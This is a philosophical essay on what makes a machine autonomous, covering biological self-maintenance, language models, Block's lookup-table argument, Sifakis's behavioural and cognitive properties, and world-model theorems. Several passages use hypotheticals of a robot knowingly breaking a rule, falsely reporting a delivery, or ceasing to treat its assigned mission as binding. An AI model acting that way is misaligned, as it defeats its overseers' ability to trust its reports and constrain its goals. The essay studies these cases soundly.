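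That leaves the third reason, which seems the best. Driving to the charger maintains the robot's supply of energy, but it doesn't produce the battery, the motors or the computer. Food gives a cell both energy and the material it uses to rebuild itself.

However, the formal definition in *Defining Agency* doesn't clearly include this requirement. It requires a network in which each process depends on another, enables another, and would run down by itself. The robot's stored charge and its driving fit that description, because the robot can't drive without charge and the charge runs out unless it drives to the charger. The system must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help maintain these processes, which the robot does by turning toward the charger.

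Barandiaran and colleagues clearly don't want this result, since they exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, and they say their definition is incomplete. They could exclude the recharging robot by adding that the processes must build or reshape the structures that carry them out. This requirement might still admit a robot whose habits grew stronger with use, faded without it, and led the robot to seek chances to practise them. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for such a robot, because they hold that being alive is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that a self-sustaining network of habits might be enough.

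### What defenders say about language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They conclude that the models don't meet the conditions of individuality and norms, and only partly meet the condition of being the source of their interactions.

On individuality, they point out that it isn't clear what the supposed agent would be. It might be the text the model is processing, the fixed mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which stays the same whatever it computes. People maintain all three. On norms, they argue that training adjusts a model to reduce an error that engineers defined, and that failure poses no risk to the model.

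Barandiaran and Almendros are less severe about the remaining condition, that a system be the source of what it does. A bare model reacts to a prompt and keeps no memory afterwards. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his aims. Developers give models similar help by adding external memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other models to work with. These additions make the system more of a source of what it does, but the two philosophers still call it an automaton, because it carries out operations without human intervention but can't define its own identity and norms. Engineers draw the line between automatic and autonomous very differently, and put most planners on the autonomous side.

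Some of the evidence behind this judgement is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that models lack norms partly because models never realise they have made a mistake unless somebody prompts them. But the agent on the simulated island realised its mistake and cancelled its own juggling record without a person prompting it, although software kept telling it to continue. This does not affect their other argument, that nothing is at stake for the model, because a false record would have done the agent no harm.

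Jaeger goes further and argues that the biology limits what machines can do. He thinks "algorithmic mimicry" would be a better name for artificial intelligence, because algorithms only imitate agency and their goals always come from outside. He adds that algorithms work in a "small world" of well-defined problems, while organisms live in a large one where they first have to work out what is relevant. He therefore expected algorithms to be unable to use common sense, set their own goals, handle ambiguity or create new ways of representing what they know.

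The last of these predictions has failed. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, models that hadn't been told the rules invented their own notation for what they found and used it to win. Jaeger had said that no algorithm could create a new representation at all, so this result counts against him even though, as he could fairly reply, a grid of coloured cells is a small world. Robotaxis also handle most city traffic well, and city traffic isn't a small world in any ordinary sense. Jaeger's claim about how organisms are organised could still be true, but it doesn't allow anyone to predict what a machine will be unable to do.

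In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) distinguish *agentic* systems from *agential* ones. Agentic systems, such as tools built on language models, give an impression of agency, while agential systems produce and maintain themselves, which so far only organisms do. They call the agency of language models a "facade" over mathematical operations on large arrays of numbers, and suggest that AI research might do better without the idea of an agent.

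Gardner and Baulin's complaint about vague terms is justified, and they admit that their own are hard to measure too. Their argument from mathematics is weaker. Describing a brain entirely in terms of cells and chemicals doesn't show that its owner has no goals, and the same is true of describing a system in terms of numbers. To exclude the language model, they must rely on self-production, so their case is only as strong as the biological view.

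### A question about life or about control?

One reply to the biological view is that it explains what it is to be alive, while engineers want to know what controls a machine's behaviour. If the hospital gave its robot a workshop where it made and fitted all its own parts, the robot would maintain itself, but it would deal with a flooded corridor exactly as before. A bacterium also maintains itself, but it can't plan. Self-production therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for executive autonomy, or choosing how to pursue a goal.

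Gomila and Müller chose a definition of cognition that isn't tied to biology, because ruling out artificial systems from the start would beg the question. But they also thought that a full-blown agent needs self-sustaining processes, which in 2012 they considered very far from current technology. So one can reject the biological definition and still think that organisms have something important that machines lack.

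Defenders can answer that control always serves some goal, and that the robot's goals are the hospital's. This is a good answer if the question is about motivational autonomy, or where goals come from. It also rebuts the claim, implied by Varela's original position, that only living things can govern their own behaviour. But it doesn't address the narrower claim that only a self-maintaining system has anything at stake in its goals.

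### Could a machine maintain itself by degrees?

A robot could take over its own upkeep gradually, first recharging itself, then replacing worn wheels from a store, then making the wheels. Whether each step would bring it closer to autonomy depends on the version of the self-maintenance view. Varela held that a system either produces itself or doesn't, so a robot that made every part except its computer chips would not count as producing itself. Froese and colleagues contrast this with the philosopher Mark Bickhard's position that a system is autonomous to the extent that it actively contributes to its own persistence. By that standard, even the recharging robot has a little autonomy, and it would gain more as it took over more of its upkeep.

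Even under the strict version, an artificial system could one day be autonomous. Varela thought that people could in principle make self-producing systems at will, and chemists have been trying to build simple cell-like ones since the early 1990s. Jaeger expects that truly general artificial intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. If a cell built there would count as autonomous, then the delivery robot must fail to qualify because of its organisation, not because it has a designer.

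A simulated metabolism is a harder case. Varela, Maturana and Uribe published the first computer model of a self-producing system in 1974. In such a model, simulated molecules build a simulated membrane that keeps them together. Researchers disagree about whether this is self-production or only a representation of it. Jaeger thinks it is only a representation, because software doesn't make the hardware it runs on. If the simulated membrane bursts, the computer keeps running. Rubin and colleagues accept that people can simulate many aspects of life but deny that any algorithm fully captures how a living thing produces the conditions of its own existence.

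In 1979 Varela widened the definition to cover systems that don't physically manufacture their parts, requiring only that the processes generate one another and form a unit in whatever space they occupy. A simulated cell could qualify if a computer's memory counts as such a space, but not if the parts have to be physical. Even if it did qualify, its norms would concern its simulated membrane, so installing it in the delivery robot wouldn't give the robot a stake in reaching the ward unless the cell's survival depended on the deliveries.

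### Deciding for oneself while others do the upkeep

People depend on others for much of their upkeep. A patient on dialysis needs a machine and nurses to stay alive, but can still refuse an operation. If this dependence doesn't take away the patient's autonomy, it seems unfair to call a robot non-autonomous just because porters repair it.

This reply is incomplete because defenders of the biological view don't require self-reliance. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent may need a community to develop and survive. The patient's cells also keep making themselves with the nurses' help, while the robot doesn't make any of its own parts.

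The patient is still a useful example, because a body can be maintained without the person making decisions, and some decisions work against the body. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that when a nurse looks after someone, the care serves that person's norms, but the person isn't acting. An unconscious patient may even maintain a body well without deciding anything. Refusing treatment, however, is a significant decision that sometimes harms the body, and a hunger striker acts directly against metabolism. According to Mossio, the theory of biological autonomy requires an agent's behaviour to help maintain the organisation that makes it possible. If a theory considered only metabolism, it would be hard to count the hunger strike as an action under it.

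Its defenders have seen the problem. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, had already defined behavioural autonomy as decoupled from metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that human goals rest on a network of habits, interests and plans that a person keeps up by acting. On this view, the hunger striker gives up food to remain the person who made the protest. This account is plausible, but it moves the source of the norms from the body to something more like a character, and it doesn't require that character to belong to a body that makes itself.

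So the example of the patient refutes the version of the view that ties every decision to metabolism. Against the version based on habits, it shows only that a robot's dependence on porters doesn't by itself rule out autonomy. The robot would still need commitments that its own activity sustained and that it could lose by acting against them. A delivery robot with a stored list of goals has no such commitments. The answer is less obvious for a language-model agent that keeps notes for months and returns to its own projects, because its notes shape its later actions, which in turn shape the notes.

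## Can these functions be specified without saying how the system is built?

A hospital ordering a delivery robot could specify only results, such as getting medicine to the ward within twelve minutes without hitting anyone. This is a behavioural specification. If the hospital also required internal functions, such as a model of the building and a planner, the specification would be functional. People call both specifications independent of implementation, but they depend on different claims.

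The *behavioural claim* is that inputs and outputs alone determine whether a machine is autonomous. The *functional claim* is that autonomy requires certain internal functions but no particular technique for carrying them out. A machine that gave all the right outputs without these functions would be a counterexample to the behavioural claim but not to the functional claim.

In 2018, Sifakis concluded that autonomy "should be associated with functionality and not with specific techniques". His statement belongs with the functional claim, because he was summing up a paper about five internal functions. "Functionality" could also mean whatever a machine does for its users, which would make this the behavioural claim, but his reasons for excluding the thermostat count against that reading. He excluded it partly because it has an explicit controller, a complete rule that engineers wrote in advance,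 yet a thermostat that worked out afresh when to switch the heater on could heat the room in exactly the same way.

### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that one system can need several kinds of description. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises their schemes. Marr's *computational* level describes the task, which for a delivery robot might be finding the quickest safe route. His *algorithmic* level describes the steps, such as searching a map, and his *hardware* level describes the chips that carry out those steps. A behavioural specification stays at the computational level. A functional specification goes partway into the algorithmic level, because it requires the steps to include consulting a model but doesn't specify the algorithm.

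Dennett described three stances that an observer can take. An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts the robot's movements from its masses and voltages. One who takes the *design stance* predicts them from what its parts are for, and one who takes the *intentional stance* treats the robot as having beliefs and desires. Someone who knows that the robot "wants" to reach the ward and "believes" the main corridor is flooded can predict that it will take the service corridor, without knowing anything about its wiring. Dennett thought, roughly, that a system is an agent if the intentional stance is the most useful way to understand it.

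In *The Knowledge Level*, the computer scientist Allen Newell (1981) proposed something similar for engineers. He observed that AI researchers already divided an intelligent agent into functions, such as perception and memory, without specifying how they were implemented. He argued that computers also have a level of description above their programs. At this *knowledge level*, an agent has only goals, knowledge and a set of actions, and it follows one law, the principle of rationality: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

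Suppose a robot has two goals, to reach the ward by the next round and to stay dry. It knows that the main corridor and the lift both lead to the ward, and that the lift and the service corridor are both dry. The service corridor is too slow, so only the lift meets both goals. Newell's rule for combining goals selects the actions that serve both, so it predicts that the robot will take the lift. If no action served both goals, the rule would give no answer, and an observer would have to know the robot's preferences or look at its program.

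A knowledge-level description mentions knowledge and goals but doesn't divide the agent into working parts, so it is closer to a behavioural specification than to a functional one. Newell treats knowledge as a potential for action and leaves how an agent stores it to the level below. A robot that looked up every turn in a table of correct answers would "know" the way as well as one that searched a map. Newell thought that a full description of an intelligent system also needs the program level.

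### Can one robot replace another?

In 2023, Sifakis proposed a way to compare two systems by behaviour alone, the *replacement test*. The testers choose a task, a context *C* in which both systems will work, and a success criterion *P*. System *S*<sub>1</sub> can replace system *S*<sub>2</sub> if, for every input *t*,

*P*(*t*, *C*[*S*<sub>2</sub>](*t*)) ⇒ *P*(*t*, *C*[*S*<sub>1</sub>](*t*))

Here *C*[*S*](*t*) is what system *S* does in context *C* when it receives input *t*, and the arrow means "implies". So *S*<sub>1</sub> has to succeed wherever *S*<sub>2</sub> succeeds.

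Suppose a hospital is considering replacing an old delivery robot (*S*<sub>2</sub>), which follows stored routes, with a new one (*S*<sub>1</sub>), which plans its own. The context is the hospital, with its doors, lifts and staff. A trip succeeds if the medicine arrives within twelve minutes and the robot hits nobody.

| Input | Old robot | New robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | Arrives in 4 minutes | Arrives in 5 minutes |
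| Fire door shut | Arrives in 10 minutes | Arrives in 8 minutes |
| Corridor flooded | Stalls in the water | Arrives in 8 minutes |

If these were the only inputs, the new robot could replace the old one, but the old one couldn't replace the new one because of the flood. The result depends heavily on *P*. With a limit of four and a half minutes, the old robot would succeed only in the clear corridor and the new one would never succeed. Then either the old robot or one that never left the dock could replace the new one.

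Sifakis calls two systems *equivalent* if they succeed on exactly the same inputs. This is a weaker condition than having the same policy, because one robot might turn left and another right and both arrive in time. Equivalence doesn't by itself show that either system is autonomous, since two lift controllers can be equivalent without being autonomous. It is relevant to autonomy only if the task requires autonomy, for instance if the robot must cope without help in conditions its designers didn't expect.

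Nobody can test a real robot on every input. Sifakis points out that testers can do this only if a system has no memory and a finite range of inputs. His standard for a robot is one failure in 100 million hours. To be 95 per cent confident from testing alone that a robot met it, a hospital would need about 300 million hours of testing without a failure, which would take one robot more than 34,000 years.

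Testers therefore have to generalise from the cases they try, and how safely they can do so depends on how the system is built. In experiments Sifakis cited in 2026, simulated driving systems handled a difficult scenario and then failed an easier version of it, so testing only the hardest cases isn't safe for those systems. Even a purely behavioural requirement can be hard to verify without some knowledge of how the system works.

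### A machine with every answer written down

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known argument against judging minds by behaviour alone. Block imagined a list of every conversation that people could type in an hour, limited to those in which one party always replies sensibly. The list would be enormous but finite. When a judge types a sentence, a machine with this list finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines and repeats the process.

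Block imagined a machine that would reply sensibly to anything for an hour because its programmers had thought of every reply in advance, including any clever puns. He thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block extended the argument to robots. An intelligent being's eyes could work like a camera that turns each scene into a grid of black and white dots. Only a finite number of sequences of these grids can occur in a given time, so programmers could in principle write a table with a response to each sequence. A delivery robot with such a table would turn toward the service corridor when water appeared, without comparing the routes.

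Block's subject was intelligence, but his argument applies at least as well to autonomy. Hager and colleagues would class a robot that looks up every action in a complete table as automated, while under Antsaklis's definition it is as autonomous as a planner with the same results. One can accept Antsaklis's verdict, or hold that an autonomous system has to work something out and reject the claim that autonomy can be specified by behaviour alone.

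Block thought that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would display its own intelligence rather than its programmers', just as children's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped to produce it. He also didn't think that a mind has to work like a human one. If Martians wrote for human journals and traded with people, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology turned out to be different. His argument rules out one way of producing behaviour and allows many others, as the functional claim requires.

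Another of Block's examples is harder for the functional claim to handle. A computer calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and uses the results to control a robot that behaves as the person would. Block was inclined to say that this computer isn't intelligent either, though he admitted that the point needed discussion. But if the person plans with a mental map, the simulation contains something that plays the same part and determines where the robot goes. There is no obvious reason for a specification that leaves the technique open to exclude it. Someone who accepts the functional claim should probably reject the table and accept the simulation.

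*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the problem with the machine is its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. The machine's answers would certainly go out of date, since a list written last year contains no sensible answers about today's news. But Block had already pointed out that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still be intelligent.

### Could anyone build the table?

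The obvious reply to Block is that his table is impossibly large. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table with one response for each possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10<sup>400</sup> entries. A robot's table would also be impossibly large. Suppose its sensor divides the floor ahead into 100 squares and reports each one as clear or blocked, which gives 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible readings. If the robot's action depends on its last ten readings, which might cover one second, the table needs 2<sup>1000</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>301</sup>.

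Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition and any coherent counterexample refutes a definition. That seems right, but the size of the table still matters to people who use behaviour as evidence. If a robot handles vastly more situations than it could store answers for, it must be doing something other than looking them up. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) similarly defends behavioural tests against Block's conclusion, while conceding that a table could pass some of them.

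The reply about size also fails in a small building. With 20 junctions, ten destinations and six doors that may each be open or shut, there are 20 × 10 × 2<sup>6</sup> = 12,800 situations. An engineer could run a planner once on each situation, save the answers and load them into a robot that has no planner. This robot would make the same turns as the planner.

Another reply is that a table can't handle cases its makers didn't foresee. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and can't supply 13 × 12. This is a good objection to any table that people could make for a hospital, but Block's imaginary table has an entry for every pattern the sensors can register, so its programmers would have had to foresee every case, including floods.

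Sifakis offered a version of this reply in 2023. He accepted that a finite table of questions and answers could in theory pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. But he argued that a table couldn't do the same for tasks whose inputs are physical quantities, because these can take infinitely many values. His objection doesn't seem to apply to a system that uses Block's camera. The position of a bed in a corridor can vary continuously, but a camera with a fixed number of pixels and brightness levels can produce only finitely many images, and the table needs entries only for sequences of those images.

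### Behavioural and cognitive properties

By 2026, Sifakis had come to think that people cannot learn everything they need to know about an agent from its behaviour. He distinguishes *behavioural properties*, which concern the relation between inputs and outputs, from *cognitive properties*, which concern how the agent decides. Safety, security and usefulness are behavioural, while honesty and responsibility are cognitive. He holds that nobody can determine an agent's honesty or responsibility from its external behaviour.

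Suppose a hospital forbids robots to enter its isolation ward, and two robots take a short cut through it. One has no record of the rule. The other has the rule in its knowledge base and overrides it to save time. An observer sees the same trip twice, but by Sifakis's definition only the robot that has the rule acts irresponsibly, because it satisfies

does(*x*, *a*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬right(*x*, do(*x*, *a*), *N*))

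This means that agent *x* performs action *a* and knows that the norms *N* in its knowledge base don't permit that action (∧ stands for "and", ¬ for "not"). Sifakis defines dishonesty in the same way, as says(*x*, *p*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬*p*). A robot that reports a delivery as complete is dishonest if it knows that the parcel is still on board, but only mistaken if its sensor has failed.

To apply these formulas, an inspector has to find out what the agent knows. Sifakis concludes that people can attribute cognitive properties to an agent only if its architecture makes its knowledge accessible, as his own architecture does. He also concludes that current AI systems lack such an architecture. This is a change from 2023, when he dismissed talk of machines' beliefs and intentions as technically irrelevant because nobody could test for them by observing behaviour.

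The conclusion is too strong, because an agent may know something even if we fail to find out that it does. A hospital can't inspect a porter's memory, but it can often establish whether the porter knew a rule by asking questions and looking at what the porter did on other days. If a robot avoids the isolation ward whenever it has time and cuts through only when it is late, that is some evidence that it has the rule. A single trip can't show conclusively whether it does, but a hundred varied trips might come close, unless the robot is running something like Block's table.

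An accessible knowledge base is also not enough by itself, because a robot could store the rule about the isolation ward without its planner ever using it. Sifakis recognises this, since he wants inspectors to examine the agent's reasoning as well as its stored knowledge.

Sifakis supports his position with the philosopher John Searle's *Chinese room*, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. But Searle meant this to show that no program understands anything merely by manipulating symbols. If his argument works, it applies to a program with a well-organised knowledge base as much as to any other. Block's table supports Sifakis's position better because it gives a reason to treat some programs differently from others.

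### Did Sifakis change his mind?

The view that autonomy doesn't depend on technique remains, although the new requirement for an architecture with accessible knowledge may seem to contradict it. Sifakis still describes his architecture as a set of functional components and states that it doesn't prescribe an implementation.

That demand concerns what people can find out about an agent rather than what the agent can do. Suppose a manufacturer sells two identical robots but encrypts the knowledge base of one, so that only that robot can read it. Both robots plan, monitor themselves and manage their goals in the same way. The hospital has good reason to trust the encrypted robot less, but it would be strange to call that robot less autonomous.

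Sifakis's two positions are consistent if the 2018 one is about what makes an agent autonomous and the 2026 one is about what makes it trustworthy. The texts support this reading, since he discusses cognitive properties as part of trustworthiness and had already warned in 2018 that machine-learning components are poorly suited to behavioural modelling, so engineers who want guarantees have to treat them as black boxes.

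In practice, however, the requirement for access favours some techniques over others. Sifakis wants designers to combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, and he argues that drawing inferences from stored knowledge requires a formal representation that current machine learning doesn't support. A network that spreads its knowledge across millions of weights could meet his requirement only if researchers learned to read that knowledge reliably. Someone who accepts his 2018 account of autonomy could therefore still find that he would approve very few ways of building a hospital robot.

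### Where does the robot end?

Even a specification in terms of inputs and outputs requires deciding what counts as part of the system. Suppose a delivery robot gets stuck twice a day and a remote operator steers it free. The same physical setup can be described as a robot that needs outside help or, if the operator is counted as part of the system, as a system that solves its own problems.

Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on such choices, which they call a *reference frame*. They divide the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed into four. A frame has to specify the system's boundary, the causal variables that determine whether the system is the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

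The condition about goals shows the problem most clearly, because we can describe anything as pursuing a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour face a related difficulty. If every outcome has a reward of zero, no action is better than any other, so whatever the agent does is consistent with that reward. To rule this out, researchers need a further principle, such as preferring simple explanations.

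Whether a system adapts depends on the frame too. A robot that goes left when the corridor is clear and right when it is flooded adapts if any change in output counts, but not if its policy has to change, because it follows the same rule throughout. The choice of frame matters when turning the functional claim into a measurable test. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes that an agent must irreversibly transform the information it receives and be able to adapt that transformation over time. A fixed table of turns seems to fail this condition. A route planner whose program never changes also fails, unless updating its map counts as adapting the transformation.

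The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had similarly argued in 2004 that whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. For example, an observer who records only the table robot's turns can't distinguish it from a planner, but one who also records the steps between sensor and motor can.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples don't justify going that far. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, but it has a correct answer once somebody chooses the frame, and people usually have good reasons for choosing the ground. A hospital that pays the remote operators has a reason to draw the boundary around the robot, because it wants to know how many operators it needs, while a patient waiting for medicine cares only about the whole service. Abel and colleagues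 acknowledge that how to choose a frame is an open question and that they haven't yet defined frames mathematically.

Newell would have resisted the idea that these levels exist only in the observer's mind. He pointed out that most electronic circuits can't be described as logic circuits, so when one can, that is a real fact about the circuit. Something similar seems true of goals. A rolling rock stops when it meets a wall, but a hospital delivery robot finds another way to the same ward. Describing the robot as having a goal predicts what it will do when its path is blocked, whereas ascribing a goal to the rock adds nothing to the physics. An observer still has to choose which changes to try, but some descriptions fit the results better than others.

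### When the goals change

The replacement test needs a success criterion that stays the same. Suppose the robot spends 20 minutes inspecting corridors after a leak and delivers some medicine late. It fails the hospital's twelve-minute criterion. The manager might still have approved of the inspection, in which case the criterion is out of date.

Somebody outside the robot has to limit which goals count. If the hospital instead judged the robot by whatever goal it was pursuing at the time, a robot that adopted the goal of staying at the dock would succeed every day.

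One way to do this is to separate an agent's mission from its goals, as Sifakis's 2026 account does. Designers can then fix the mission and the invariant goals, such as never hitting anyone, and let other goals change. A hospital could accept any new goal from its robot that serves the delivery of medicine and respects those limits. This works for a robot that only generates goals, but it is much less secure for one that can also revise the standards by which it judges them, because it might stop treating the mission as binding.

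An agent that retains information from one week to the next is no longer quite the system that the testers examined, even if its goals stay the same and nobody has updated it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them that AI agents weaken, including that behaviour is repeatable, that evidence stays current and that objectives are stable.

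In the replacement test, this means the robot may succeed on input *t* on Monday and fail on the same input on Friday. The formula can be repaired if *t* stands for everything the robot has sensed since it was first switched on, but then the testers will almost certainly never have tried the history the robot has on Friday.

Richard and colleagues suggest making narrower claims that evidence can support, for example about a limited range of missions or about constraints that software enforces while the agent runs. They also want some of the evidence to come from monitoring agents in use and test results to have expiry conditions, so people would have to keep deciding whether to use the system.

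Sifakis anticipated part of this in 2018. He argued that engineers could no longer rely on establishing correctness at design time by listing each harmful event and preparing a recovery from it, and that autonomous systems would have to manage their own resources and recoveries while running. He thought rigorous methods for designing such systems were still a long way off.

If a robot's goals can change, the hospital can't list all the right outputs in advance, so it has to specify something about how the robot chooses its goals. It can still ban the robot from the isolation ward, which is a behavioural requirement because anyone can check it by watching where the robot goes. But if it requires the robot to weigh every new goal against the urgent deliveries before adopting it, that requirement is functional, and checking it means looking inside the robot.

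## What do proofs and experiments show about behaviour and inner structure?

Several recent theorems come close to showing that behaviour alone can reveal whether an agent has one particular function, an model of its environment. They show that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must contain information about how its environment works, however its makers built it. Researchers have also examined trained and evolved networks directly to find out what produces their behaviour.

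### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Researchers use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and programs that generate video, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it for a set of probabilities, one for each way an action can change the state of the environment. For a delivery robot, one might be a 70 per cent chance that a push opens a door that sticks.

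Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states after each action never change. The agent must observe the exact state, choose its actions without randomness, and accept goals that require completing a sequence of subgoals or any one of several such sequences. A goal's *depth*, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For goals up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent, where *δ* is the agent's failure rate. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained.

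Suppose researchers want to find out what a robot has learned about the door that sticks. They give it a goal that involves pushing the door ten times, with the door closed before each push. The robot's first move commits it to one of two ways to succeed, either the door opening at most *r* times or the door opening more than *r* times. If the door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, the best choices are as follows.

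| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

The robot switches options when *r* goes from 6 to 7. An ideal robot would switch there only if the probability were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the researchers can estimate the probability from the robot's first moves, without watching any pushes. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, they can recover the whole model.

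A less than ideal robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For the door, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has an error of at most about 0.23 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but its error at depth 1,000 is still at most about 0.06. An agent that can pursue very long goals, even unreliably, must therefore have accurate information about its environment.

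Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions and trained agents on increasing amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank with goal depth at about the rate expected from the theorem.

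### Agents that need no model

The theorem does not extend to agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose a robot has to be through one of two doors after its next action. It only needs to know which door is more likely to open, so its best choice is the same whether the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 or 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at such goals, nobody can recover a useful estimate of the probabilities from its policy. Brooks's robots, which wandered around rooms without a central model, don't contradict the theorem because they couldn't take on long sequences of goals.

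The theorem also guarantees little about an agent's knowledge of rare events. Suppose a pipe bursts on one trip in 1,000. At depth 100, with a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate of this probability could be wrong by almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. The robot could treat a flood as impossible and still be competent by the theorem's standard. If its description of the environment has no state for a flooded corridor, the theorem doesn't apply to floods.

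An earlier paper by Richens and Everitt, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), proved that agents that adapt to changes in their environment must have learned which things cause which. This is a stronger conclusion, because adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose an alarm always sounds when a fire door shuts. A robot can achieve all its goals without having learned whether the alarm shuts the door or the door sets off the alarm. But if an engineer disconnects the alarm, the robot must have learned this to predict whether the door will still shut.

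### Extensions in 2026

The 2025 theorem covers only agents that never act at random and can observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For randomised agents, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose between the two options by coin toss would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

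The extension to limited observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the real state of the environment and the agent can achieve one without knowing it. In the proof, the best strategy is to commit to the more likely option and then move at random until the goal is complete. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. A hospital would certainly impose such a penalty. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all.

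Cifuentes also simplifies the goals, which in the original proof combine a huge number of alternatives, such as every order in which six of ten pushes could succeed. Two alternatives are enough. For example, a robot that knows the door well would bet on three openings in a row (a chance of 0.34) over one failure (0.30), but on one failure over four openings in a row (0.24). From these two choices, researchers could conclude that the door opens between about 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

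These are still unusual tasks for a delivery robot. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) raise this objection to the original theorem in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, and instead consider an agent with one ordinary objective, to collect as much reward as possible. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, learning the best policy gives exactly *N* log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits of information about the environment, where *N* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions.

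With 20 junctions and four actions at each, this comes to 40 bits. There are 4<sup>20</sup> policies, and each is best in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which is best narrows the possibilities to one of those shares. A complete model of the same environment would need 20 × 4 × 19 = 1,520 separate probabilities. A robot that does one job perfectly may therefore contain very little information about the building.

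Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that an agent be competent on average, which is closer to what anyone could measure. Nayebi also proves that some agents need memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but turning left leads to the ward 90 per cent of the time from one and 10 per cent from the other. The robot must bet on whether turning left will take it to the ward. If it remembers which corridor it entered, it can be right 90 per cent of the time. If its memory doesn't distinguish the corridors, it will be right only half the time on average, however it bets. A robot that does much better than this must remember something about its past.

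Such bets don't always reveal the model. A robot that gives a left turn a 60 per cent chance of success makes the same bet as one that gives it 90 per cent. To tell them apart, researchers would have to offer alternatives with known odds. For example, only the first robot would choose a lottery ticket that wins 70 per cent of the time over the left turn.

Another of Nayebi's results comes closest to proving that the same behaviour requires the same inner structure. Suppose two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither has a memory that makes more distinctions than the tests require. Their memories must then sort past experience into the same groups, though they may encode the groups differently. The condition on memory is strong, since a large network may record much that no test requires. The result also covers only what the agents remember, and they could use the same memory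 differently to choose actions.

### A model without a planner

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that a model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The title of the conference proceedings version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), could suggest such a use, but "contain" describes the result better than "need".

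The proof leaves open whether an agent plans, because a lookup table could produce the same behaviour. Suppose an environment has 20 states and five actions, and the agent is given either-or goals that involve 100 attempts at an action. There are 20 × 5 × 20 × 101 = 202,000 goals of the kind the proof uses. An engineer could work out and store the best first move for each one, along with 400 entries that give the best way from any state to any other. A robot with these two tables would perform perfectly on all these goals, and researchers could recover an accurate model from its choices, even though it would never predict where an action leads or compare two courses of action.

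This table would fit easily in a robot's memory, so the usual reply to Block, that his table is impossibly large, doesn't work here. The robot would fail if given other kinds of goals, and an agent that could handle every goal of that depth could hardly store all its answers, but the proof doesn't require such an agent. The proof therefore shows that a competent agent has certain information, but leaves open whether the agent plans.

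### Planning inside a trained network

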